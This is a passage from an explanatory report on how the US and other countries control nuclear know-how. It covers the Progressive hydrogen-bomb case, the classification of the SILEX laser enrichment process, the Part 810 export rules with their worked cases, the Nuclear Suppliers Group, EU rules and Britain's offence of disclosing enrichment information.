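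The Commission softened the doctrine for new methods of separating isotopes. Research on methods other than gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge can stay unclassified until it shows a "reasonable potential" for separating practical quantities of special nuclear material. In a 1972 public notice, the Commission told anyone working on such methods to inform it once they had demonstrated a process, so that it could give instructions on secrecy. This spares early research, but a private inventor can learn that an idea is a state secret just when it becomes valuable.

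### Student papers

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, used public sources to write a paper on the design of an atomic bomb, with the physicist Freeman Dyson as his supervisor. The paper made him famous. Some accounts say that the government classified it, while others say only that officials took an interest in it or took it away.

The public record gives some reason to doubt that there was a formal classification in Phillips's case. In 1980 Paul McCloskey, a Republican congressman who wanted to reform the law, set out the cases he knew of in which the Department of Energy had classified work that its author believed came from open information. He counted nine people in the House Committee on Government Operations' report, and Phillips is not one of them. This is weak evidence, because McCloskey was mainly concerned with events after 1977.

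The list does include a student, Dmitri Rotow of Harvard. In May 1978 Rotow found a weapon report on the shelves of the public library at Los Alamos, the New Mexico town that houses the weapons laboratory, and wrote a paper about it. The Department classified the paper. When he returned a year later, he copied a second report, and a librarian discovered that officials had declassified it by mistake. Rotow's case is a less clear example than Phillips's of someone working out secrets independently, because at least some of his material came from the government's own files.

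### *United States v. Progressive*

Howard Morland, a freelance reporter with little scientific training, spent months in 1978 reading published material about the hydrogen bomb and questioning scientists, some of them government employees. He wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, to show that the secrecy around the weapon served mainly to discourage public debate. The government learned of the article before publication and asked the magazine to leave out the technical passages. When the magazine refused, the government sued. On 26 March 1979 Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction that stopped publication while the case continued.

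The government argued that some of the content of Morland's article had never appeared in public, and that even public facts could become secret when an author had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" them into something that threatened immediate and irreparable harm. It conceded in its brief that a minor proportion of the secret data was available in scattered sources. It did not argue that Morland had stolen documents or held a clearance.

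In response, the magazine cited *United States v. Heine*, a Second World War case. Heine had used magazines, catalogues and conversations to compile reports for Germany on the American aircraft industry, and an appeal court had found that gathering information anyone could lawfully find was not espionage. The government relied instead on cases in which courts had held that a leak does not declassify a secret, and that an expert's ability to piece together missing details does not make those details public.

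Warren sided with the government. He found concepts in the article that were vital to how the weapon works and that he could not find in the public realm. He added that even where the information was public, Morland had needed skill to pick out what was relevant and put it together. This second point goes much further, because if skill in assembling public facts can make the result secret, writers who understand the subject better may say less about it.

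#### Intent

An injunction requires a threatened offence, so the editors' state of mind mattered. Nobody suggested that they wanted to help an enemy, but the statute requires only reason to believe that the data will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Warren held that the government had met that burden. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster. Once the government had told the editors of that danger, it was hard for them to claim they had no reason to believe in it.

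This made the injunction much easier to get than a conviction. At hearings in March 1980, the Justice Department and the FBI indicated that they had little hope of convicting private citizens under the Act, because a jury would have to be sure beyond reasonable doubt of the author's state of mind. Cheh thought the "reason to believe" standard was so easy to meet that it endangered ordinary debate about nuclear policy.

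#### Why no higher court ruled

The magazine appealed, and the Supreme Court declined to make the appeal court move faster. Meanwhile other people were repeating Morland's exercise. Chuck Hansen, a private citizen who collected information about nuclear weapons, wrote an 18-page letter arguing that government scientists had already published the concepts the Department now wanted to suppress. He sent it to members of Congress and several newspapers. The Department classified the letter, and the government went to court to stop a student paper in Berkeley, the *Daily Californian*, from printing it. On 16 September 1979 the *Madison Press Connection* printed it in full. The injunction no longer had anything to protect, so the government dropped the case, and the appeal ended without a decision.

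The settlement took another year. In September 1980 the court released about 95% of the secret briefs and exhibits, and the government said it would not prosecute anyone. The magazine had to pay its own legal costs of about $250,000, and Warren refused to erase his orders from the record.

The Department told Congress that the Act had been "an effective legal mechanism" and that only "unfortunate factual developments" had defeated it. McCloskey replied that the law had plainly failed, since the information was in print and nobody would be charged. He asked Eric Fygi, a Department lawyer, whether the threat of using the law was now the Department's main weapon, and Fygi answered that this "may very well be true". McCloskey had the better case on the facts. The lawsuit had also confirmed that the article was accurate, despite the "no comment" policy. One of the unanswered questions in the committee's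 report was why the government had done this.

Threats weighed more heavily on government scientists, whose careers depended on clearances. Four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn in April 1979 to complain that the Department was misusing classification. The Department classified their letter and released it the day before a congressional hearing on the subject. It did the same with a memo by two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory who had argued for declassifying work on fusion.

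### Prior restraint and irreversible harm

American courts treat prior restraints, which block speech before publication, as the most suspect limit on speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. An earlier decision, *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), had allowed for rare exceptions, such as stopping publication of the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

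Warren thought that the hydrogen bomb article belonged among the exceptions. The Pentagon Papers were history, and the government had not shown why their release would damage national security, whereas this article concerned a working weapon and Congress had passed a law on exactly that subject. The decisive point was that a court could later correct a mistaken ban on the article, though the ban would be a serious loss of liberty, but nobody could undo the spread of thermonuclear weapons. Warren wrote that most judges who had to choose between the right to life and freedom of the press would choose the chance "to continue to breathe".

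The argument is strong if publication would make a catastrophe more likely, but Warren claimed only that it might speed up a country's programme. Because the possible harm was so great, he accepted even a small and speculative contribution to it as enough. A court could use the same reasoning to suppress a great deal of physics.

Cheh's main constitutional objection was overbreadth. The First Amendment requires narrow laws, and the definition covers so much that it threatens speech that endangers no one. Under the "clear and present danger" test, the government can punish words that are meant to provoke imminent lawless action and likely to do so. Cheh doubted that a weapon article would meet this test, because a writer who sets out technical facts isn't urging anybody to do anything. Defenders of secrecy can reply that the test was designed for political agitators and isn't much use for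 judging the danger of a technical recipe, which does its harm by enabling readers who are already willing.

Publication cannot be undone, and this also supports both sides. It is the best reason to act before a secret appears, since a later prosecution cannot retrieve it, but it makes the doctrine pointless for anything already in print. Floyd Abrams, a lawyer for the press, told the House subcommittee that public material cannot be "rebottled as a secret". He proposed excluding such material from the Act according to how widely it was known, regardless of who had released it. McCloskey introduced a bill to exclude lawfully published data and anything derived from it, and to require a specific intent to do harm. Congress did not change the definition.

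### SILEX

After criticism from public interest groups, the Department limited its use of the doctrine. Under a 1998 regulation, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy could classify privately generated information, and they had to do so personally and in writing. The Department also had to announce each case in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

The first announcement concerned a laser enrichment process that Silex Systems, an Australian company, had been developing since 1992. The American enrichment company USEC had bought the rights to evaluate and develop it in 1996. The process, Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation, uses precisely tuned light to excite molecules containing one uranium isotope so that they can be separated from the rest. In June 2001 the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process*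 (2001) declared parts of the process Restricted Data. The notice is a few sentences long and does not identify them.

The owners did not object. Secrecy News (2001), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted an official who called the process "non-adversarial". The owners had commercial reasons to accept classification. According to *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology*, a company account, the United States and Australia had signed a cooperation agreement in 2000 to make commercial use in America possible, and both governments classified the technology in June 2001. Classification also protects the technology from competitors, although it limits whom the company can hire and sell to.

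Secrecy News later described SILEX as the only time the government had classified privately generated information, then corrected itself. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, director of the Department's Office of Classification, remembered at least one other case, involving a technology similar to atomic vapour laser isotope separation, which uses lasers on uranium vapour. His predecessor, Bryan Siebert, added the KMS work of the early 1970s. The KMS example is less clear because the company had agreed to a contract. No public source describes the vapour case in detail. Still, together with the centrifuge firms, these cases suggest that formal notices record only a fraction of the times officials have told private inventors to keep their work secret.

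LIS Technologies, a company in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, is developing a different laser enrichment process. In a letter to the NRC, *Submittal of the Standard Practice Procedures Plan*, the company says it wants the NRC to inspect and approve its closed area before the Department of Energy "declares its technology as classified Restricted Data". In October 2026 the NRC approved the company's plan for protecting classified matter (LIS Technologies, 2026), but the site still needs a security clearance. The company is treating classification as a normal stage of development and building the secure rooms in advance.

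#### Laser enrichment in 2026

No commercial laser enrichment plant is operating yet, but one now has a licence. On 30 November 2026 the NRC authorised Global Laser Enrichment to build and run a plant at Paducah, Kentucky, next to the old gaseous diffusion works. The review took 16 months (NRC, 2026). Global Laser Enrichment holds the rights to SILEX. Silex Systems owns 51% of the company, and the Canadian uranium producer Cameco owns 49%.

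The plant would first process depleted uranium, the material left over after enrichment. The Department of Energy has agreed to sell the company more than 200,000 tonnes of it. The licence also covers reactor fuel enriched to as much as 8%, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026). The plant would cost $1.76 billion and Cameco will buy its entire output, according to WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* (2026). The owners have not yet made a final investment decision. They hope to start production by the end of 2030, according to Fakti.bg's *US approves first laser uranium enrichment plant*.

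A licence does not guarantee that a plant will be built. The company held an earlier licence for a plant at Wilmington, North Carolina, and gave it up in January 2021 without building the plant, although NRC records show that it kept a test loop running there. Still, the SILEX case shows that a private technology can reach the market despite secrecy, at least when its owners cooperate.

### What the courts have not decided

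No appeal court has decided whether Restricted Data includes what a private person works out without government help. Warren's opinion assumed that it does, without discussing the doctrine by name, and as a district judge's ruling it does not bind other courts. The Supreme Court has never considered whether the Act's injunction power is constitutional when the government uses it against a publisher. No court has settled how many public facts an author must combine, or how cleverly, before the result becomes secret. The same question would arise over a language model's answer.

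The position of inventors is just as uncertain. Parks believed that the government could restrict how they use their own discoveries without paying them, but the centrifuge firms never sued and SILEX's owners consented, so neither case tested this. It is also unclear whether a private company that has signed no agreement must obtain clearances for its staff, as the Department would expect, or need only avoid passing the data to people who might misuse it, as Cheh argued. An inventor who refused to cooperate could force an answer, but would risk a criminal charge and losing the government's help in bringing the invention to market.

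## Which unclassified know-how may not be passed to foreigners?

An American engineer can design a civilian power reactor using only unclassified information, but the law restricts sharing the design with foreigners. The Atomic Energy Act forbids people under American jurisdiction to take part, even indirectly, in producing special nuclear material abroad unless the Secretary of Energy authorises it. This restriction covers ordinary power stations because they produce some plutonium. The Department of Energy applies it through Part 810, its regulation on unclassified nuclear technology and assistance given to foreigners.

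### How three agencies divide the work

Broadly, the Department of Energy controls know-how and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls equipment and material. The Commerce Department controls goods with both nuclear and other uses, and the related software and technology. According to *Critical US Export Controls For Civil Nuclear Power Projects*, an overview by the law firm Steptoe, all three agencies draw on the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries.

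The NRC's regulation, 10 CFR Part 110 (eCFR, *Export and Import of Nuclear Equipment and Material*), defines an export as the physical transfer of nuclear equipment or material to someone in a foreign country. Emailing a drawing of a reactor vessel to a Polish company is not an export under Part 110, but it is a transfer of technology under Part 810. A company that sells the vessel itself needs an NRC licence for it and has to satisfy Part 810 for the drawings and training. Some NRC licences also cover the technology that accompanies the goods, and Part 810 then doesn't apply to that technology.

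Commerce, rather than the NRC, controls items with ordinary industrial uses, such as bulk zirconium and the simulators and process control systems that reactor operators use. Sometimes the responsible agency depends on the buyer's purpose. The NRC licenses very pure graphite and deuterium (heavy hydrogen) for use in a reactor, and Commerce handles them for other uses. The NRC normally controls depleted uranium, but the State Department controls it in weapons, and Commerce controls it in products that use it only for its weight.

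*Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, leaves out anything that another agency controls exclusively. But many items are not under one agency's exclusive control, and the bureau warns exporters that they may have to comply with more than one set of rules.

### What Part 810 covers

Part 810 covers the nuclear fuel cycle from chemical conversion of uranium through enrichment, fuel fabrication, reactors and reprocessing, but not uranium mining or milling. It also covers the production of heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons, and accelerator systems designed to make plutonium or uranium-233.

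The regulation controls "technology" for these activities, which the Department of Energy's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016) defines as the technical data or assistance required for the development, production or use of a covered plant or its specialised equipment. Development covers everything before production, from the design concept to prototype testing. Use includes operating, installing, maintaining or repairing equipment, and any one of these is enough. An operating manual is therefore controlled technology, and so is even brief advice on how to read it. Assistance also includes consulting, training and the use of computer codes. The rules apply to any amount of technology, and the Department considers what the technology is, who will receive it and how long the arrangement will last.

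For power stations, Part 810 covers the reactor vessel and everything inside or attached to it, the equipment that controls the power level, and the equipment that holds the water or gas cooling the core. It does not cover the rest of the plant, which is similar to a coal-fired plant. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* includes backup diesel generators and switchyards as examples of what is not covered. Part 810 also does not cover storing or transporting spent fuel, unless the work is connected with reprocessing.

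### General and specific authorization

The Secretary of Energy gives permission in two forms. A general authorization is a standing permission for a class of activities, so the exporter needs no individual licence but usually has to report afterwards. A specific authorization is permission the Secretary grants in response to an individual application. The form required depends on what the exporter wants to share and with whom.

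| Know-how | Listed destination | Any other destination |
|---|---|---|
| Designing, building and running civilian power reactors | General | Specific |
| Uranium conversion and ordinary uranium fuel | General | Specific |
| Operational safety advice for an existing civilian reactor | General | General, if the country has suitable IAEA safeguards and the Department approves in writing first |
| Enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water, plutonium fuel, and reactors built to make plutonium | Specific | Specific |
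| Published information and the results of fundamental research | None needed | None needed |

The list of destinations, an appendix to Part 810, had 51 entries in June 2026 (Department of Energy, 2026). CustomsMobile's *Generally Authorized Destinations*, a copy from January 2026, includes most of Europe along with Argentina, Japan, Kazakhstan and South Africa. One entry is the IAEA, and Chile qualifies only for activities under a single agreement.

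A country can be listed only if it has a "123 agreement", a treaty-like agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. The U.S. government must also have no other policy or security concerns about the country. For this reason, China and Russia are not on the list even though both have 123 agreements (Morgan Lewis, *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 Generally Authorized Destination List*, 2026).

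Until 2015 the appendix listed the countries that needed specific authorization. The Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015), the first full revision since 1986, replaced it with a list of approved destinations. The change matters most for countries that officials have overlooked, which now need specific authorization until the Secretary adds them to the list.

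#### Know-how that always needs specific authorization

An American company needs case-by-case permission to share enrichment or reprocessing technology with any foreign country, including allies such as Britain and Japan, because no general authorization covers it. The rule is this strict because both processes can yield weapon material directly. The permission requirement is also how the government still restricts reprocessing know-how, which it largely declassified in the 1950s.

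Under the regulation published by the Department of Energy, the category includes separating isotopes of any element if the technology could be applied "directly or indirectly" to uranium or plutonium. A company that makes pure isotopes for hospitals can therefore fall under the same rule as a centrifuge plant.

The Secretary of Energy can grant specific authorization only with the State Department's agreement and after consulting the Departments of Defense and Commerce and the NRC. The Secretary considers, among other things, whether the receiving country is in good standing on its non-proliferation commitments. For enrichment, that country's government must also give written assurances. Neither general nor specific authorization permits the transfer of classified information, or any activity that the exporter knows, or has reason to know, is meant to help somebody design, build or test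 a nuclear explosive.

Exporters decide for themselves whether a general authorization fits their case. If they are unsure, they can ask the Department, which normally answers within 30 days. This advice has limited legal force, because normally only a written interpretation from the Department's General Counsel binds the Department.

### What Part 810 leaves out

Section 810.2(c) excludes uranium mining, medical isotopes made without special nuclear material, and exports that the NRC, the State Department or Commerce has already authorised. It also excludes fusion reactors, except for supporting systems that separate hydrogen isotopes, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile. For universities and the public, the most important exclusions are those for publicly available information, publicly available technology and the results of fundamental research.

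Information is publicly available if it is generally accessible to the public without restriction, as a marketing brochure, a magazine article or a talk at an open meeting is. A document that a buyer can get only from the seller, and may not pass on, is not publicly available. The same test applies to tours of working power stations, so visitors of any nationality may come if the guide keeps to areas and information that any member of the public could see.

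Fundamental research is basic or applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The Department's guidance gives three university projects as examples. In the first, a government pays for the research and the students will publish their theses. In the second, a corporation pays on the same terms. Both are fundamental research. In the third, a corporation may review the results before publication and remove anything it wants to keep as a trade secret, so the project is subject to Part 810 if it concerns a covered activity.

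Commerce has its own definition of fundamental research (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023), which depends on whether the researchers have accepted restrictions on publication for proprietary or national security reasons. The two tests usually give the same result, but a university with a project near the boundary has to check both.

Before 2015, sharing public information was a generally authorised activity. Now it is outside the regulation altogether. This matters because the Secretary can revoke a general authorisation, as the Secretary did for Colombia and Egypt in December 2022. The Department has no comparable power over published science.

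Despite the exclusion, interpretation or analysis of public information may be controlled if the analysis itself is not public. For example, an American consultant might give a seminar to a foreign utility using only documents from the NRC's public database. The consultant can hand over the documents without authorization, but may need authorization to explain privately what they imply for the utility's own reactor.

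There are two decent reasons for the seemingly perverse rule that the consultant may tell the whole world something but not one customer. A ban on publishing unclassified science would be a prior restraint and would raise the constitutional problems seen in *The Progressive* case. Private help is also often more useful to the recipient than a paper, since an adviser can answer questions, correct mistakes and pass on some of the tacit knowledge that papers leave out. The weakness is that the rule depends on how the information travels and not on how much harm it could do, so it may restrict a fairly dull private memo but not a very useful published paper.

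### Deemed exports

Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner can count as an export even if the technology never leaves the United States. If an engineer in Ohio shows reactor design data to a Brazilian colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to Brazil, known as a deemed export. If the colleague works for an American company in a third country, sharing the data there is a deemed re-export.

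Under Part 810, a foreign national is someone who is not an American citizen or national, a lawful permanent resident (a "green card" holder) or a protected person such as a refugee. The rule therefore doesn't apply to an employee with both American and Chinese citizenship.

When an employee has several foreign citizenships, such as French and Iranian, the Department considers all of them and advises the employer to ask first. Living permanently in France doesn't cancel Iranian citizenship, but formally renouncing that citizenship generally does. Commerce instead uses the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so it could treat the same employee as only French.

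American power stations employ many foreign nationals, and applying separately for each would be slow. The 2015 revision added a general authorization for citizens of unlisted countries who work at plants with an NRC licence. Under the eCFR's *Generally authorized activities*, the person must work lawfully for an American employer, sign a confidentiality agreement and pass the NRC's checks for unescorted access to the plant, and the employer must report the arrangement. In effect the Department relies on a security check that the plant must carry out anyway. The authorization does not cover enrichment or other sensitive technology.

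### Four cases

#### A professor publishes a reactor physics paper

Part 810 does not restrict a published academic paper on reactor operation. The Department of Energy's guidance also exempts the draft, as long as someone has properly authorised its release and the author clearly intends to publish all the results. Under those conditions, a professor can send the manuscript to a colleague in Beijing for comments.

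The exemption covers work the professor intends to publish. If an industrial sponsor can strike out passages, the project was not fundamental research, and the full version is controlled. If a foreign reactor company reads the paper and hires the professor to apply the method to its own core, that work is consulting. The professor then has to check whether the company's country is on the list and, if it is not, apply for specific authorization.

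None of this overrides classification. Civilian reactor physics has been open for decades, but a paper that also covers submarine reactors could contain Restricted Data, and Part 810 cannot authorize its release.

#### A foreign student joins an enrichment project

If the project is classified, the student needs a clearance, which they will probably not get, rather than an export authorization. If it is unclassified, the answer depends on who may publish the results.

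Suppose a university is studying a new way to separate isotopes and will publish everything. The results are fundamental research, and a student from any country may share in them. But the student may need permission to read a manual that an equipment maker lent in confidence, because the manual is not a result of the research. And if the method begins to show a reasonable potential for separating useful quantities of uranium, the government may regard the work as Restricted Data, even if the university planned to publish it.

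If an enrichment company sponsors the project and keeps the results, the student needs specific authorization before seeing the technical data, whether the student is Canadian or Chinese. The authorization for staff at licensed plants doesn't apply, because it excludes enrichment. A student who holds a green card needs no authorization under Part 810, whatever their country of birth.

How strict the rules are depends more on whether the results are kept secret than on how dangerous the subject is. To put foreign students on an enrichment project without paperwork, a company would have to publish what it learns, which no enrichment company is likely to do.

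#### A vendor's engineer advises a plant abroad

An engineer from an American reactor vendor who helps a utility in France or Japan works under the general authorization, and the company reports the work afterwards. India is not on the list, but the vendor can notify the Department and use a "fast track" to advise a utility there if the plant is already running under IAEA safeguards and the advice concerns operational safety, such as an assessment of the chance of an accident. The Department aims to answer within 45 days, but the engineer has to wait for written approval even if it takes longer.

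The fast track doesn't cover advice for a plant still under construction, so help with best operating practice at a new Indian reactor would need specific authorization, even if it is meant to make the plant safer. In a radiological emergency that threatens the surrounding population, the vendor can act if it gives the Department written notice in advance and the Department does not object within 48 hours.

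Steptoe points out that feasibility studies and bids can also trigger controls, long before any equipment ships. A general sales presentation based on brochures does not. If the customer has to sign a non-disclosure agreement before the technical discussion, that is a fair sign that the discussion includes controlled information, unless the agreement protects only prices.

The country where the technology ends up matters more than the country that asks for it. If a Canadian company asks for technology for a Candu reactor, the vendor has to find out where the reactor is. If it is in an unlisted country, the Department treats the transfer as if the vendor had made it directly to that country. The vendor must also have an agreement that bars the Canadian company from passing the technology on without the Department's written consent.

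#### A reactor simulation code goes online

Reactor designers rely on programs that calculate how neutrons behave in a core. Two well-known ones, OpenMC and MCNP, use the Monte Carlo method. They follow simulated neutrons one at a time through a model of the reactor, using random numbers to choose what happens at each collision, and combine a very large number of these histories to estimate how the whole reactor behaves.

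OpenMC began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its developers publish the source code under a licence that lets anyone download, use and change it. It is therefore publicly available technology, and no one has to check a user's nationality. MCNP comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which does not publish it. The government treats the code as export-controlled, so users apply for a licence through a software centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which vets them before releasing it. Many researchers outside the United States have licensed copies.

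The physics in the two programs overlaps heavily, and textbooks describe the method. The law treats the programs differently because only one set of developers published its program. MCNP has been tested against experiments for longer, which is an advantage to a designer, but a user whom Oak Ridge turns away still has a capable alternative. The control on MCNP therefore restricts access to the code and its validation more than it restricts the ability to simulate a reactor.

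Help with a free program can still be restricted. An OpenMC developer's answers on a public forum are public, but privately building a model of a new reactor for a Russian design bureau is assistance with reactor development and needs specific authorization.

Computer codes are a routine part of the licensing system. In *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2025), the Department of Energy estimates that about a tenth of the organisations affected by Part 810 are small businesses, and that their applications often involve computer codes. Those businesses reported that a first application took up to 40 hours of legal help. That is a modest cost for a reactor vendor, but it may lead a three-person software firm to turn down a foreign customer.

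### Penalties

Anyone who breaks Part 810 can face a civil penalty of up to $127,973 per violation (Department of Energy, *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties*, 2024). Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a month of unauthorised advice could cost about $3.8 million. The maximum has not risen since 2025. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) cancelled the 2026 increase because a government shutdown had prevented officials from collecting the price data for it (OMB, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's maximum for exports under Part 110 is $372,240 per violation per day (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026).

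The Department set its procedure for these penalties only in January 2023. According to Pillsbury's *DOE Issues Final Rule On Part 810 Civil Penalties*, companies asked the Department to exempt inadvertent violations. It refused, but said it would consider the degree of blame when setting the amount. Pillsbury, which had commented on behalf of clients, complained that the rule left companies unsure how the Department would count the days of a continuing violation. The complaint is reasonable, because an engineer may give advice in one afternoon that a foreign customer uses for years, and it is not obvious when such a violation ends.

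Under the Atomic Energy Act, a wilful violation can bring ten years in prison, or a life sentence if the offender intended to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. In 2017 a federal court in Tennessee sentenced Szuhsiung Ho, an American nuclear engineer, to two years for conspiring to help a Chinese state nuclear company without authorization. Ho had recruited American specialists to advise on reactor technology, including computer codes. Prosecutors did not have to prove that anything they shared was classified.

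### Changes since 2025

The basic structure of Part 810 has not changed since 2015, but the list of approved destinations has grown. The Secretary added the Philippines and Singapore in September 2025 and Thailand in April 2026. Morgan Lewis advised that companies with pending applications for ordinary reactor technology in Thailand could withdraw them. The Department presents the additions as part of its response to Executive Order 14299, which directs agencies to promote American nuclear exports. It is also automating more of its online licensing system.

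The Secretary can change the list quickly. The Department amended the appendix to add the Philippines and Singapore without inviting public comment, because it reasoned that the Secretary's decision had already taken effect and comments could not change it. The Secretary can remove a country in the same way.

The Department of Energy also left Part 810 off the list of regulations it proposed to put on a timetable for expiry in 2026, although Part 810 rests on one of the laws named in the President's order. This is probably because the order exempted permitting regimes that Congress had authorised. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's sunset rule, by contrast, amends Part 110.

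The Atomic Energy Act prohibits unauthorised help to foreign nuclear programmes, and Part 810 sets out the Secretary of Energy's standing permissions. If Part 810 expired, the prohibition would remain, and an American engineer might need individual permission to advise a power station in Canada.

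## How do other countries control the same knowledge?

Most countries that export nuclear technology restrict know-how as well as goods, and they coordinate their rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group can't punish anyone, so each member applies its own laws, which differ a good deal. The American rules on unclassified know-how apply mainly when a foreigner receives it, but British law makes it a crime to disclose certain enrichment information to anybody. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands have a treaty to keep their shared centrifuge technology secret, but A. Q. Khan still took some of it to Pakistan.

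### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Supplier governments began meeting in London in 1975, a year after India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The group now has 48 members, who coordinate their export controls voluntarily, according to *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, a guide from VERTIC, a London non-profit that advises governments on treaties.

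Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group publish their guidelines through the IAEA, which circulates them as INFCIRC/254 but does not write or enforce them. For example, the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) contains a letter that the group's South Korean chairman sent on behalf of the member governments.

Part 1 of the document covers nuclear material and equipment made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants. Its list is called the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards. An early version, the IAEA's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2000), tells suppliers to release listed items "or related technology" only after the recipient's government formally promises not to use them for nuclear explosives.

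Part 2 covers goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, such as certain machine tools and high-strength metals. Members adopted it in 1992, after inspectors found how much of this equipment Iraq had bought for a secret weapon programme. Under the *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology*, suppliers should refuse a sale that would help a country without nuclear weapons to make nuclear explosives or run a nuclear plant outside safeguards. They should also refuse if there is an unacceptable risk that the buyer would divert the goods to either use.

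#### Technology on the lists

Both parts define technology as specific information required to develop, produce or use a listed item. Members should examine a request for the technology as strictly as a request for the item itself, as far as their national laws allow. A licence for a dual-use machine also covers the minimum know-how the buyer needs to install, run and repair it, but not the know-how to build another.

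The Nuclear Suppliers Group is stricter about enrichment. Since 2011 its guidelines have asked suppliers to avoid, as far as practicable, sharing know-how for designing and making enrichment equipment. They also ask suppliers to sell plants on terms that do not let the recipient copy them. Urenco's practice of withholding its technology from the countries that host its plants fits this approach.

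The controls on technology do not apply to information in the public domain or to basic scientific research. Information is in the public domain if someone has made it available without restrictions on passing it on, and copyright does not count as a restriction. Basic scientific research is work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles or observable facts, without a specific practical aim.

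The second exemption, for basic research, differs from the American one for fundamental research, which includes applied work that the researchers intend to publish. A university project on a better way to separate isotopes has a practical aim, so the group's exemption may not cover it, even if the students will publish everything. The results become exempt once they are published, but the guidelines do not make clear whether the researchers need permission to publish them.

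#### Countries outside the group

Russia and China are members of the group, but India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and North Korea are not. India and Pakistan applied in 2016, but the group admits members by consensus, and China has resisted admitting India while India stays out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members had nevertheless agreed in 2008 to let suppliers trade with India's civil nuclear programme.

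Non-members have some obligations too. Since 2004, Security Council Resolution 1540 has required every member of the United Nations to maintain export controls on nuclear-related items, including technology. But it leaves the details to each government, and a law may do little if nobody enforces it.

### Electronic transfers from the European Union

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation turns the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists into law that binds companies and individuals directly. National authorities issue licences, and each member state sets its own penalties.

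The EU's dual-use regulation counts sending controlled technology to someone outside the EU by email, fax or any other electronic means as an export. Putting a file on a server where a colleague outside the EU can open it also counts, as does describing the technology in enough detail over the telephone. Most nuclear technology on the EU list also needs a licence to move between member states, although dual-use goods can usually move freely within the EU.

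European law has no general rule like the American one on deemed exports, so a French engineer who shows reactor data to a Brazilian colleague in the same Paris office has not exported it. The nearest equivalent covers technical assistance to visitors who live outside the EU. The provider needs permission if the authorities have warned that the help may serve a weapon programme. This rule is easier for employers to follow, but it relies on officials knowing which visitors to worry about.

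The exemptions for public information and basic research have had one serious test in court, in a case about bird flu. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before an American journal published his research on how the virus could spread between mammals. He applied under protest and received the licence. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling whether the exemptions covered the work. An enrichment researcher in Europe therefore can't be certain before publication that a paper is exempt.

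### Britain's disclosure offence

The UK Parliament passed the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act a few months after the attacks of September 2001. Section 80 lets ministers prohibit the disclosure of information about uranium enrichment, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. *The Uranium Enrichment Technology (Prohibition on Disclosure) Regulations 2004* impose this prohibition on anyone in the United Kingdom, and on British nationals and companies abroad.

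The offence covers information about enrichment equipment, its design, its software or how to use it, if that information would help somebody enrich uranium or make, adapt or test the equipment. Information about equipment that no longer exists also counts. As in American law, there is no minimum level of enrichment. The offence does not cover reactor design, which Britain controls mainly through export licences.

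A person commits the offence by disclosing the information to help with such work, or by being reckless about whether it might help. Recklessness includes recognising the risk and going ahead, not caring whether there is one, and failing to think about an obvious one. The last of these makes the British offence easier to commit than the serious American offences on Restricted Data, which require at least reason to believe that harm will follow.

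Under British law, an engineer in Leeds who works out a better centrifuge component alone may keep the idea and write it down, but commits a crime by describing it to a British neighbour. An American who told an American neighbour would not break Part 810, because the neighbour isn't a foreigner, but under the born secret doctrine the idea would be a state secret from the start. The British approach avoids the American question of whether inventors may possess their own discoveries, but it still raises a free speech problem, because publishing a paper is also a disclosure.

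#### Exemptions

The prohibition does not apply to information that has already been made public anywhere in the world, provided that publishing it was not a crime. If a thief puts a centrifuge drawing online, people who repeat it in Britain are still at risk of prosecution. The law of the country where the drawing first appeared can matter too, so a journalist might have to know whether a foreign source broke it. Prosecutors need not prove that the information was secret unless the defence produces evidence that it was public.

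Inventors may disclose their work to apply for a British patent. Six weeks after they file the application, anyone may disclose its contents unless the Patent Office has ordered secrecy. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's nuclear safety and security regulator, can also authorise individual disclosures or classes of disclosure. If it intends to refuse a request, it must give its reasons and allow the applicant 28 days to respond.

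The rules are slightly easier for equipment than for information. A supplier may hand over a component if it reasonably believes the government supports the recipient's work, but an engineer needs an authorisation or another exemption to explain the component.

### Shared secrets under the Treaty of Almelo

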